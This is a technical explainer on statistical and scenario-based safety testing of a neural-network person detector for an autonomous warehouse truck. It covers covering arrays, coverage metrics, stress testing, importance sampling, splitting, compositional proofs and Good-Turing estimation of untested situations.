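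Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Its efficiency grows with the number of conditions, because a test that fixes all twelve of the truck's conditions covers 66 pairs of values at once. At least 25 tests are necessary to cover all pairs, since any two conditions have 25 combinations and each test contains only one of them. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that real arrays need up to two or three times the minimum. For the truck, at one minute per test, this gives:

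| Conditions combined | Combinations of values to cover | Minimum number of tests | Three times the minimum | Time for the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,650 | 25 | 75 | 1.25 hours |
| 3 | 27,500 | 125 | 375 | 6 hours |
| 4 | 309,375 | 625 | 1,875 | 31 hours |
| 6 | 14.4 million | 15,625 | 46,875 | 33 days |

For the device with 10²⁰ combinations, one software tool covered all pairs in 180 tests.

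### How many conditions does a failure need?

The savings are worthwhile only if a few conditions are enough to trigger most failures. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on this from several kinds of conventional software. Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had records detailed enough to show which conditions caused the failure. Testing every pair of conditions would have revealed 97% of those faults, and the most complex fault required four conditions together. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six.

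*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It describes testing all combinations of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive", but adds the caveat "within reason!" and does not guarantee that this will find every defect.

These studies could count only failures that someone had noticed and explained. A failure that needs ten conditions at once is so rare that it could easily be missing from the records. Some results are also less favourable. In a planning program for a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of the flaws in the planning but only about half of those in the program's engine and interface.

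Industrial control software gives another reason for doubt, because its behaviour can depend on timing. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) describes combinatorial tests generated for 37 programs from a train control system. Such programs can use timers and memory, so a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. A covering array of single settings doesn't control that sequence. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. The truck's encounters also unfold over time, so its testers would have to include speeds and the order of events among the conditions.

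### Does the rule hold for neural networks?

It might not, because a neural network adds up the influence of thousands of pixels. In NIST's example of a two-condition fault, by contrast, a program fails when "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", a rule that someone wrote using two quantities. For a neural network, a slightly dark uniform, a slightly dim lamp, some blur and a partly hidden leg might each be harmless but together make it miss a person.

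There is little direct evidence. Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction* that a subset of the input features determined most predictions. However, they studied three fairly simple types of model on tables of data about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer, and a camera image has no comparable short list of features.

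Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) come closer to the truck's problem in *TestifAI*. They altered test inputs, for example by blurring or brightening images, and measured the share that a network still classified correctly. Engineers could multiply the results for single alterations to predict their combined effect only if the alterations acted independently. In that case, a network with 90% accuracy under one alteration, 80% under another and 70% under a third would have about 50% under all three. Because alterations may interact, Arif and colleagues trained a separate model on the results for one and two alterations and used it to predict the results for three and four. Across four image tasks and one language task, the aggregate error was below 7%.

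So tests with few alterations can predict average accuracy under more alterations fairly well. This helps find weak spots, but a prediction error of even one percentage point is a hundred times the miss rate of 1 in 10,000 that the truck may have. Blurring an existing picture is also a simpler change than making the person crouch behind a pallet.

Reports from the road show that combinations of conditions matter. NIST (2023) quotes one in which sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of rain, the car's angle and the direction of the sun. Testing all pairs of factors could miss this failure because it involves three. But we can't infer from this report how often a network's failures need more than three.

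Covering arrays still seem well worth using for the truck, because a few hundred tests take little effort to run and will probably find faults that experts did not think of. But they are not exhaustive, since a fault may depend on more conditions than the array combines. For this reason, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes them as a supplement to other techniques, such as random testing.

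### Measuring coverage, and where to put the steps

Testers want to know how much of the operating domain their scenarios cover. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of all valid combinations of a given size that appear in a data set. The four tests with the crouching worker cover 100% of pairs but only 50% of triples, so a coverage figure means little unless the combination size is also given.

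Measured coverage also depends on how testers divide continuous quantities. Suppose they run scenes with the sun at 4°, 14° and 24°. These tests cover the whole range from 0° to 30° if it is divided into three steps of 10°, but only half of it if it is divided into six steps of 5°. If glare blinds the camera only between 8° and 11°, all three tests miss the fault under either division.

Some dividing lines have a physical reason, such as the 2.5 metres that the truck needs to stop with room to spare, but the sun's angle has no obvious dividing line. The usual method treats all values within a step as equivalent. In a conventional program, a reviewer can often check this by finding the threshold in the code, but a neural network has no such threshold in its code. Finer steps reduce the risk of missing a fault but require more tests. Using ten values per condition instead of five would raise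 the minimum number of tests from 25 to 100 for all pairs, and from 625 to 10,000 for all sets of four.

### Coverage inside the network

Another approach is to measure how much of the network the tests exercise. Testers of ordinary software often measure the share of code that runs at least once, but this hardly works for neural networks, because almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output passes a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In its experiments, a small number of inputs ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons. Later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, or compare the network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data.

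Most studies have found that higher coverage is a poor predictor of whether tests will reveal faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults found and concluded that they are not a good indicator. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

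In one experiment for *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets that scored higher on one coverage measure tended to contain fewer images that had been altered to fool the network (a correlation of −0.54).

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), however, reports that tests covering more of the pathways its method had marked as critical failed more often. This suggests that a measure aimed at suspect parts of a network may do better than one that counts all neurons equally. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-driven test generation was less effective than gradient-based methods, which calculate how to change an input to make the network give a wrong output. But retraining with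 the gradient-based methods did not fix the defects that the coverage-driven tests had uncovered, so the two approaches may find different problems.

As with steps, someone has to choose the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. A newer measure called Neural Coverage avoids thresholds by using the spread of the neurons' outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this measure. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron have a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Counting only the tests that raise the figure prevents this, but the result then depends on the order in which testers run them. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have done enough. Thresholds are arbitrary, but they give coverage a fixed scale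 and ensure that it never falls as testers add tests.

### Writing scenarios as programs

Phrases such as "half hidden" and "low sun" are vague, and a table of values does not describe who moves when. Engineers can specify both conditions and movements exactly in a scenario language. One of the best known is Scenic, in which a scenario is a short program with random elements. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car follows its lane towards a stationary car and changes lane when the gap falls below a distance drawn at random between 1 and 15 metres. Each run draws new positions and a new distance, so one program produces many concrete scenarios.

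A program for the truck could place a pallet anywhere in the lane, put a crouching worker behind it, draw a sun height between 0° and 30° and have the worker stand up when the truck comes within a random distance. If every sun height is equally likely in the program but not in the warehouse, the share of failed runs is not the truck's real miss rate. (Some search algorithms can correct for this kind of difference while they look for failures.)

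A program also defines precisely which situations belong to the scenario, so software can check whether a recording matches it. Kim, Shanker and colleagues use this to look for real examples of a failure that first appeared in simulation. Their algorithm checks whether the program could have produced the opening scene, and then checks step by step whether everyone's actions fit the program. If nothing matches, the developer learns that the data set contains no example. The algorithm uses only the recordings' labels, so it can't find a worker whom the labelling missed.

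### AI agents that propose edge cases

Someone still has to think of a scenario before writing it as a program. In October 2026, Hodge and colleagues described a system that uses two language models on a laptop to generate scenarios. The researchers wanted edge cases, which they define as rare situations on the boundaries of the operating domain.

The first model reads descriptions of the environment, the robot and its safety requirements, and writes four scenarios at a time. The second criticises them, the first revises them, and a simulator runs each 50 times. If the robot completes its task in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or reaches less than three quarters of its targets on average, the system prompts for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompts for scenarios unlike the recent ones. In the terms of ISO 21448, finding a failure moves a scenario from "unknown and unsafe"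 to "known and unsafe", and engineers can then work on it.

The evaluation used a simulated robot that had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. Hodge and colleagues compared the agents' scenarios with two sets of random ones. Each method produced 512 scenarios, for a total of 25,600 runs. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs in one random set and 79.6% in the other. It completed fewer runs and hit more obstacles in the agents' scenarios.

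The worst layouts had dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. One led to 89 collisions in 50 runs, and the robot ran out of time in 15 of those runs. The tests also showed that the robot can't detect when it is boxed in, so it either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside.

Some of the extra difficulty of the agents' layouts may come from clutter alone. The agents usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random sets varied both numbers. A random set with the maximum number of each would have been a fairer test. The agents also covered the room less evenly, placing many obstacles along eight main directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using the agents alongside random generation. They also noticed that the system sometimes revised a difficult layout into an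 easy one.

All the obstacles stood still, whereas the truck's main danger is people who move. Agents could still suggest warehouse scenes that nobody on the design team had considered, such as a worker lying under a shelf to free a jammed wheel. Engineers would have to check that each scene could happen in the warehouse.

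## How can tests seek out rare failures and still measure how often they occur?

Deliberately difficult scenarios, such as those from Hodge and colleagues' agents, can expose a system's weaknesses, but the share of failed runs does not show how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification searches for any situation in which the system fails. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the failure with the highest probability in real use. Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails overall, which an assessor needs to know when deciding whether to accept the system.

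### Searching for a failure

A search for failures works better when near misses score differently from comfortable passes. Corso and colleagues therefore describe search algorithms that minimise a cost function, a number that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For collisions, this number is often the smallest distance between the two parties.

For the warehouse truck, the number could be the distance at which the network first detects the worker. At full speed, this distance must be at least 2.5 metres. If the network detects the worker at 6 metres in one scene and at 4 metres when the sun is lower, the algorithm tries an even lower sun. The algorithm needs only the inputs and the results, so it can treat the network as a black box.

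Searching for just any failure is of little use because one nearly always exists. For example, a simulated worker can leap out from behind a rack half a metre in front of the truck, and no network could prevent the collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. Its method searches for the most likely failure instead.

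Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step of a simulation, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as the worker's next movement, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as part of its reward. It also receives a large reward if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty that grows with the run's distance from failure if it doesn't. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one receives the highest total reward.

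Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They ran searches from 100 starting positions of two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Plain random simulation with the same computing time found none.

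The 18% is the share of starting positions from which the algorithm found a way to steer the aircraft into a near-collision. For the other 82%, nobody knows whether no near-collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how often near-collisions occur. Lee and colleagues also report large random simulations of a later version, which put the probability of a near-collision at roughly 2 to 4 in 10,000 encounters in the two largest data sets.

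The failures themselves were useful to the developers. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting coordination messages and were told to climb at the same rate, so they got closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. That version found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods it was compared with.

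Lee and colleagues also searched for cases in which one system fails and another doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. After retraining the truck's network, the developer could use the same technique to look for people whom the old network detected and the new one misses. A few such cases would be a good reason to hold back the new version, although finding none wouldn't prove that it is no worse.

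A list of failures doesn't show how often they occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leaves the rest unexplored. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a method that estimates the failure probability also finds failures in the process and can then identify the most likely one.

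### What plain random testing costs

The simplest way to estimate a miss rate is to draw encounters at random from the operational profile and divide the number of misses by the number of runs. Score each run 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If the true miss rate is p, one score has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing it by p gives the relative error:

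relative error = √[(1 − p) / (np)] ≈ 1/√(np)

For a relative error of 10%, np must be 100, so

n ≈ 100/p

To estimate the miss rate to within about 10%, testers need to see about 100 misses, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. At the truck's limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, this takes a million runs, or more than 33,000 hours at two minutes per staged run. The 30,000 clean runs from the zero-failure bound would show only that the rate is below the limit, not what it is. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic obstacle to measuring rare failures in simulation as this growth in the number of runs, in proportion to 1/p.

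### Testing risky encounters more often

In nearly all of those million runs, the network would detect an upright person in good light. Importance sampling replaces many of these runs with riskier encounters, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the change.

Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and t(x) its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight

w(x) = u(x) / t(x)

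If testers run a situation 500 times as often as it occurs in the warehouse, each miss there counts as only 1/500 of a miss. With mᵢ equal to 1 if run i ends in a miss and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × mᵢ

To see why this is right on average, let m(x) be the chance of a miss in situation x. The expected value of one weighted result is

Σ t(x) × [u(x)/t(x)] × m(x) = Σ u(x) × m(x) = p

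The test probabilities cancel out, leaving the real miss rate. This works only if every situation in which a miss can really occur has some chance of appearing in the test, since a situation that cannot appear adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is crouching, and that the network misses 10% of crouching people but detects everyone else. Then p is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The testers draw half their runs from encounters with a crouching person and half from the normal operational profile, which also includes a few crouching people.

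| Person in the encounter | Share in the warehouse | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 0.1% | 50.05% | about 1/500 |
| Anyone else | 99.9% | 49.95% | 2 |

About 5% of all test runs now end in a miss. Because every miss has the same weight, the relative error is the same as when estimating a probability of 5%, or about √(19/n) for n runs. Reducing it to 10% takes about 1,900 staged runs, or about 63 hours. If 95 of those runs end in a miss, the estimate is 95 × (1/500) / 1,900, or one in 10,000.

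The testers could cut the number of runs further, to 900, by drawing them all from the crouching group. But then they could not discover that the network also misses someone who is standing.

The weights are accurate only if the operational profile is. If two people in 1,000 crouch, rather than the one in the profile, the real miss rate is double the estimate, and no number of extra runs with dummies would reveal the mistake. By the same rule as before, estimating a share of 0.1% to within 10% takes about 100,000 observed encounters, which the ten-truck warehouse would need 200 years to record. But testers don't need a truck or a network mistake to count how often people crouch, so they can gather the data elsewhere, for example from fixed cameras in many warehouses.

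### A failure that nobody suspected

Now suppose that the network also misses people carrying a large mirror, and the testers don't know this. These misses are as frequent as those of crouching people, at one in 10,000 encounters, so the true miss rate is two in 10,000.

Only the half of the runs drawn from normal operation can reveal it, so each run has a chance of 1 in 20,000 of producing such a miss. The chance that 1,900 runs produce none is

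(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

In that case, the campaign's estimate is about one miss in 10,000, half the true rate. The calculated relative error is still about 10%, so the testers can't tell from the results that the estimate is too low.

In most of the remaining 9% of campaigns, the testers see one of these misses. Its weight of 2 makes it count as much as about 1,000 misses of crouching people, which raises the estimate to nearly six times the true rate. The method's estimates are still correct on average over many campaigns, but the estimate from almost any one campaign is badly wrong.

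To estimate the rate of both kinds of miss together with a relative error of 10%, the same mixture of tests would need about 500,000 runs, as many as plain random testing. The earlier reduction in runs came entirely from knowing where the network fails.

Arief and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when an algorithm searches for the risky region on its own. They tested several methods on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its tests towards the failures it has found, located only one region and underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, although the error it calculated for its estimate was mostly below 5%. A version that could concentrate its tests on two regions at once did well.

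Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that is deliberately too high. A neural network learns from earlier runs to draw a boundary around the failures, and the method adjusts that boundary until it encloses every possible failure. Importance sampling then measures the probability of the whole enclosed region. In a simulation of one car following another, they report that 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain random simulation.

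The guarantee depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. This is plausible for the paper's car, which follows a fixed driving formula and is more likely to crash if the car ahead brakes harder. It is much less plausible for the truck's camera network, which may fail only at middle distances.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

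Multilevel splitting, one form of which is called subset simulation, doesn't need a risky region to be chosen in advance. It divides a rare failure into a series of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. For the truck, the levels could again depend on the distance at which the network first reports the person:

| Level | Distance at the first report | Share of encounters from the level above |
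|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 6 m | 10% of all encounters |
| 2 | under 4.5 m | 10% |
| 3 | under 3.3 m | 10% |
| 4 | under 2.5 m (a miss) | 10% |

The miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

Testers begin with 3,600 random encounters from the operational profile, and in about 360 of them the first report comes at under 6 metres. The algorithm copies these 360 and makes small changes to each copy, such as moving the pallet by a few centimetres or lowering the sun by one degree. It rejects any change that raises the distance above 6 metres. It also accepts or rejects changes according to how common the new conditions are in the warehouse, so the copies still follow the operational profile for encounters below 6 metres. Once it has 3,600 of these encounters, it finds the share below 4.5 metres and repeats the process.

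With about 360 successes out of 3,600 runs, the estimated probability at each level has a relative error of √(0.9/360), or 5%. Four independent errors of 5% combine to √4 × 5%, or 10%. The four levels take 14,400 runs in total, compared with a million for plain random testing. That is more than importance sampling needed in the crouching example, but here the testers did not have to know that crouching was the problem.

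In practice the error is usually larger, because many copies descend from the same few encounters and resemble each other. Splitting can also miss an entire kind of failure. If the network detects people without mirrors later and later as the light gets worse, the algorithm will follow that trend towards bad light. But if the network detects nearly everyone at 8 metres and never detects a person with a mirror, there are no intermediate cases to lead the algorithm to that failure. In the problem with two failure regions, Arief and colleagues found that splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%.

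Splitting is therefore most useful when performance worsens gradually. It also requires a simulator that can make small, controlled changes, which are hard to make with dummies on a warehouse floor.

### Learning the risky region and bounding the error

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) combine an automatic search for the risky region with a confidence bound on the failure probability. They start with a set of conditions from which a controller should be able to operate safely, according to a simplified model. They then use a more realistic simulator to estimate how often the controller fails from those conditions.

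The search uses a surrogate model, which quickly approximates the simulator's results. After each run, the model updates its prediction of where failures occur and how uncertain that prediction is. The search usually picks the next test near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, especially where the prediction is uncertain. It picks some tests at random so that it doesn't get stuck in one place. The method then draws a simple shape around the predicted failures and samples from inside it.

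Because the surrogate may be wrong, only a share α of the final tests comes from this shape. The rest comes from normal operation, which keeps every weight at or below

W = 1 / (1 − α)

In the truck example, α was one half, so the largest weight was 2. Limiting the weights allows Dietrich and colleagues to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with confidence 1 − β:

upper bound = p̂ + √[2V ln(2/β) / N] + 7W ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)]

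Here p̂ is the weighted estimate, N is the number of runs and V is the variance of the weighted results. The middle term is small if the results vary little. The last term depends on the largest possible weight, even if no run with that weight ended in failure.

For the truck's 1,900 runs, the estimated miss rate is only one in 10,000, but the upper bound with 95% confidence is about 92 in 10,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from this last term. The bound is high enough to allow for the unsuspected misses of people with mirrors, but far too high to show that the truck meets its goal. Getting the last term alone down to one in 10,000 would take about 172,000 runs, more than five times the 30,000 clean runs that random testing needs. So importance sampling can measure a known weakness with relatively few runs, but this bound doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to rule out unknown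 ones.

Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on two simulated systems. In the first, a car with adaptive cruise control had to brake without hitting the car ahead. They calculated the supposedly safe starting conditions for brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s², then tested those conditions with brakes that slow it at only 3 m/s². A reference run of 100 million random samples put the true failure probability at 0.00845. The gap between the importance-sampling bound and this figure shrank almost in proportion to the number of runs, so ten times as many runs made it about ten times smaller. With plain random testing, the gap shrank roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many made it about three times smaller. Changing α hardly mattered.

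The second system was a drone with four rotors, described by 12 variables. It had to be above 0.92 metres after the first second and stay there, without rising above 1.5 metres during the five-second test. The surrogate did not capture all the failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the tests from its shape. They ran a million tests with each method and used a very high confidence level, with β at one in a million:

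| Drone result | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Reference estimate from 100 million random samples | about 0.0137 |
| Upper bound with importance sampling | 0.0138 |
| Upper bound with plain random testing | 0.0143 |

The paper's abstract claims better convergence only for the cruise control. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the certification company that employs one of the paper's authors, claims lower variance and tighter bounds for both systems. The drone's bound was about 3.5% tighter, which gives some support to the claim of tighter bounds. But the paper gives only this one pair of bounds for the drone, with no curve showing how the bounds changed with the number of runs, and there is no published variance figure for the drone to support the claim of lower variance.

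Both failure probabilities are also large compared with the truck's limit of 0.0001. Plain random testing could estimate either to within 10% in about 12,000 runs or fewer. The experiments show that the method works on moderately rare failures, but not yet how well a surrogate would find failures a hundred times rarer. DNV also makes clear that the guarantee holds only if the simulator represents the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate.

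### Proving part of the system and testing the rest

All these methods treat the machine as a single unit. Compositional methods divide the problem into parts and combine the results, which reduces the number of test runs needed if testers can prove something about one part or reuse tests of another.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into components, each with a contract that states what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a mathematical proof, a set of simulations or an explicit assumption, for example that a sensor meets its manufacturer's specification. The tool checks the proofs and calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system is safe.

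One of their two examples is an emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. It uses the median, or middle, reading. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, however wrong the camera is, because it always falls within the range of those two readings. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance is accurate whenever the radar and laser are working within their specified conditions. The proof covered 35% of the simulated situations, so they spent all their testing time on the other 65%.

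The second example is a drone flying along a wall in the wind. Here the proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the situations. The table compares the results with those from testing each system as a whole for the same eight hours.

| System | Confidence | Safe in at least (whole system tested) | Safe in at least (ScenicProver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 99.8% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 99.9% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

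ScenicProver gave a better bound on the brake's failure rate after 15 minutes than ordinary testing did after eight hours. But the bounds fell by only about 36% and 51%, close to the share of situations that did not need testing. A proof that covers half of all encounters should therefore halve the remaining uncertainty, but the drone's bound would have to fall about twentyfold to reach one failure in 10,000.

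These results depend on the sensors meeting their specifications and the separate pieces of evidence being independent. For the brake, Vin and colleagues also assumed that full braking slows the car as expected with a probability of at least 99%. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

The approach also suits learned components, which developers often retrain. The proof about the median doesn't depend on the camera, so it remains valid when the camera's network changes, and only the tests in the other situations have to start again. The proofs for the brake took significant time to write by hand, but an AI coding tool wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Since separate software checks every proof, an error by the tool should not let a false claim pass.

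### Reusing tests of shorter scenarios

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) divides the journey instead of the machine. Statistical model checking runs many simulations to estimate how often a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. The researchers test short scenarios separately and combine the results to predict how the system will perform in longer ones. For the truck, the short scenarios could be a straight aisle, a corner and a loading bay, which occur in a different order on each route.

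How the truck leaves the aisle affects how it enters the corner, so multiplying the results would be wrong. If separate tests of the corner usually start at 1 m/s but trucks tend to leave the aisle at 2 m/s, the tests contain too many slow starts. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. They weight each corner run by the probability of its starting state at the end of the aisle, divided by that state's probability in the corner tests. They also track progress on a requirement from one scenario to the next, for example whether the vehicle has already made its one allowed stop.

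The method assumes that the controller's next action depends only on the current state. If the controller stores the last position of a worker who has just gone behind a shelf, the state must include that stored position. The starting states in each separate test must also cover the states in which the previous scenario can end. If trucks sometimes reach the corner at 2 m/s but no corner test starts at that speed, reweighting the other tests cannot replace the missing runs.

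The evaluation tested a simulated car with a neural controller on seven combinations of road sections, each against four requirements, making 28 cases. With 1,000 runs per short scenario, most predictions were within a few percentage points of the results from 1,000 runs of the full journey. The largest difference was 11.6 percentage points, between a probability of 31.0% from full simulation and 42.6% from the combined method. The researchers attribute this to starting states that did not match well enough.

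In 15 minutes, the combined method produced an average of 14.6 times as many runs as full simulation. Its estimates differed by an average of 0.029 from those it had given with 1,000 runs per short scenario, while those from full simulation differed by an average of 0.039 from its own results with 1,000 runs. These differences measure each method's consistency with itself, not its accuracy. When both methods had the same total computing time, the average differences were practically equal, at 0.038 and 0.039.

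The real saving therefore comes from reusing the same short runs for many journeys. A warehouse operator who often changes the truck's routes could get quick estimates for each new route without simulating it from start to finish. But even an error of 0.029 is 290 times the truck's permitted miss rate. At this accuracy, the method can help developers compare routes and find weak ones, but it can't confirm that dangerous misses are rare enough.

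## What do passed scenario tests say about the remaining risk?

Suppose the truck's developer runs every scenario on a list and the network detects the person every time. The warehouse operator wants to know the remaining risk, which is the probability of a dangerous failure in real use after testing and repair. A perfect score isn't enough to determine that probability, because the list may test a scene that occurs once a year as often as one that occurs every day, and some encounters in the warehouse may not resemble anything on the list.

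Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even high coverage doesn't translate directly into an estimate of safety, because coverage measures record which parts of the input space the tests have exercised.

### Adding up the risk

To get such an estimate, engineers can divide the operating domain into logical scenarios and find the probability of failure in each. They multiply each probability by the share of real encounters that belong to that scenario, then add the results. Zhao and colleagues give this sum for scenarios that together cover the whole operating domain. A real list has gaps, so the sum needs one more term:

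total risk = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ + s₀p₀

Here sᵢ is the share of real encounters that belong to scenario i, and pᵢ is the miss rate in that scenario. In the last term, s₀ is the share of real encounters that fit no listed scenario, and p₀ is the miss rate in those encounters.

Take a list of three scenarios for the truck, with no misses in any run:

| Person in the encounter | Share of encounters | Clean runs | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) | Adds at most |
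|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 98.8% | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2.96 in 100,000 |
| Pushing a cart | 1% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crouching | 0.1% | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All listed scenarios | 99.9% | 103,300 | | 4.96 in 100,000 |

Misses in the listed scenarios therefore come to less than 5 in 100,000 encounters, half of what the goal allows. The testers used nearly all the runs on the most common scenario. A rare scenario needs few runs because it makes up a small share of encounters, so uncertainty about its miss rate adds little to uncertainty about the overall rate. If the testers had run each of the three scenarios 300 times, they could have claimed only that the network misses fewer than about 1 person in 100.

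(Strictly, three separate bounds at 95% confidence hold together with a confidence of only 85%. Getting back to 95% for all three takes over a third more runs.)

The runs within each scenario must also resemble the way that scenario occurs in the warehouse. Testers often let an algorithm pick the harder versions, and must then correct the result by importance sampling.

Now suppose that one encounter in 1,000 fits none of the three scenarios. Nobody has tested the network on those people, so in the worst case it misses all of them:

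4.96 in 100,000 + 1 in 1,000 ≈ 10.5 in 10,000

The total is 10.5 missed people per million operating hours, about ten times the goal. More runs of the listed scenarios can't lower it much, because 10 of the 10.5 come from encounters that aren't on the list.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic. The truck would still meet its goal if the network detected 95% of the people in unlisted encounters, and a network that performs so well on the listed scenarios might do that. But the people in unlisted encounters are the most likely to look unlike anything in the training data. Testers could check the detection rate by restaging a random selection of recorded encounters that fit no scenario. Sixty runs without a missed detection would support the 95% figure, but cameras would have to record about 60,000 encounters to capture sixty that fit no scenario.

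### Estimating what the list leaves out

Engineers need a basis for the figure of one in 1,000. They can get one by fixing the list first, then counting the encounters in new recordings that don't fit it. If all of 60,000 encounters fit, the share of encounters missing from the list is below 5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

In practice engineers tend to add each new kind of encounter to the list as soon as they see it. The recordings then contain nothing unlisted, however much is still missing. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gets round this by counting the types that occurred exactly once. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula for the unseen share, where N₁ is the number of such types and n is the number of observations:

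unseen share ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose cameras record 2,000 encounters and engineers sort them into 45 types. Two types, a person on a stepladder and a person carrying a mirror, occur only once each. Dividing these two by the 2,000 encounters gives an estimate that about one in 1,000 future encounters will be of a type the cameras have never recorded.

This works because each of the 2,000 encounters, except those with the stepladder and the mirror, has a type that also appears among the other 1,999. Two encounters out of 2,000 would therefore have been new to someone who had seen all the rest, and the next encounter has about the same chance of being new. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this chance the missing probability mass.

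With only two such types, the estimate is rough, since chance could easily have produced none or four. If the true unseen share is 5 in 100,000, engineers need about 20,000 encounters before they can expect even one type that occurs once, and the ten-truck warehouse would take 40 years to record that many. Fixed cameras in many warehouses would be quicker, but would give only an average across the sites.

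Types of situation recorded only once may also be a risk. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method from situations missing from a machine-learning system's data to those with too few examples, and lets the developer choose how many are too few. The general Good-Turing formula estimates the share of future encounters that will be of types seen exactly k times as (k + 1) × Nₖ₊₁ / n. If four of the 45 types occurred twice, about 2 × 4 / 2,000, or 4 in 1,000, of future encounters will be of a type with one recorded example. Adding the unseen types brings the total to 5 in 1,000.

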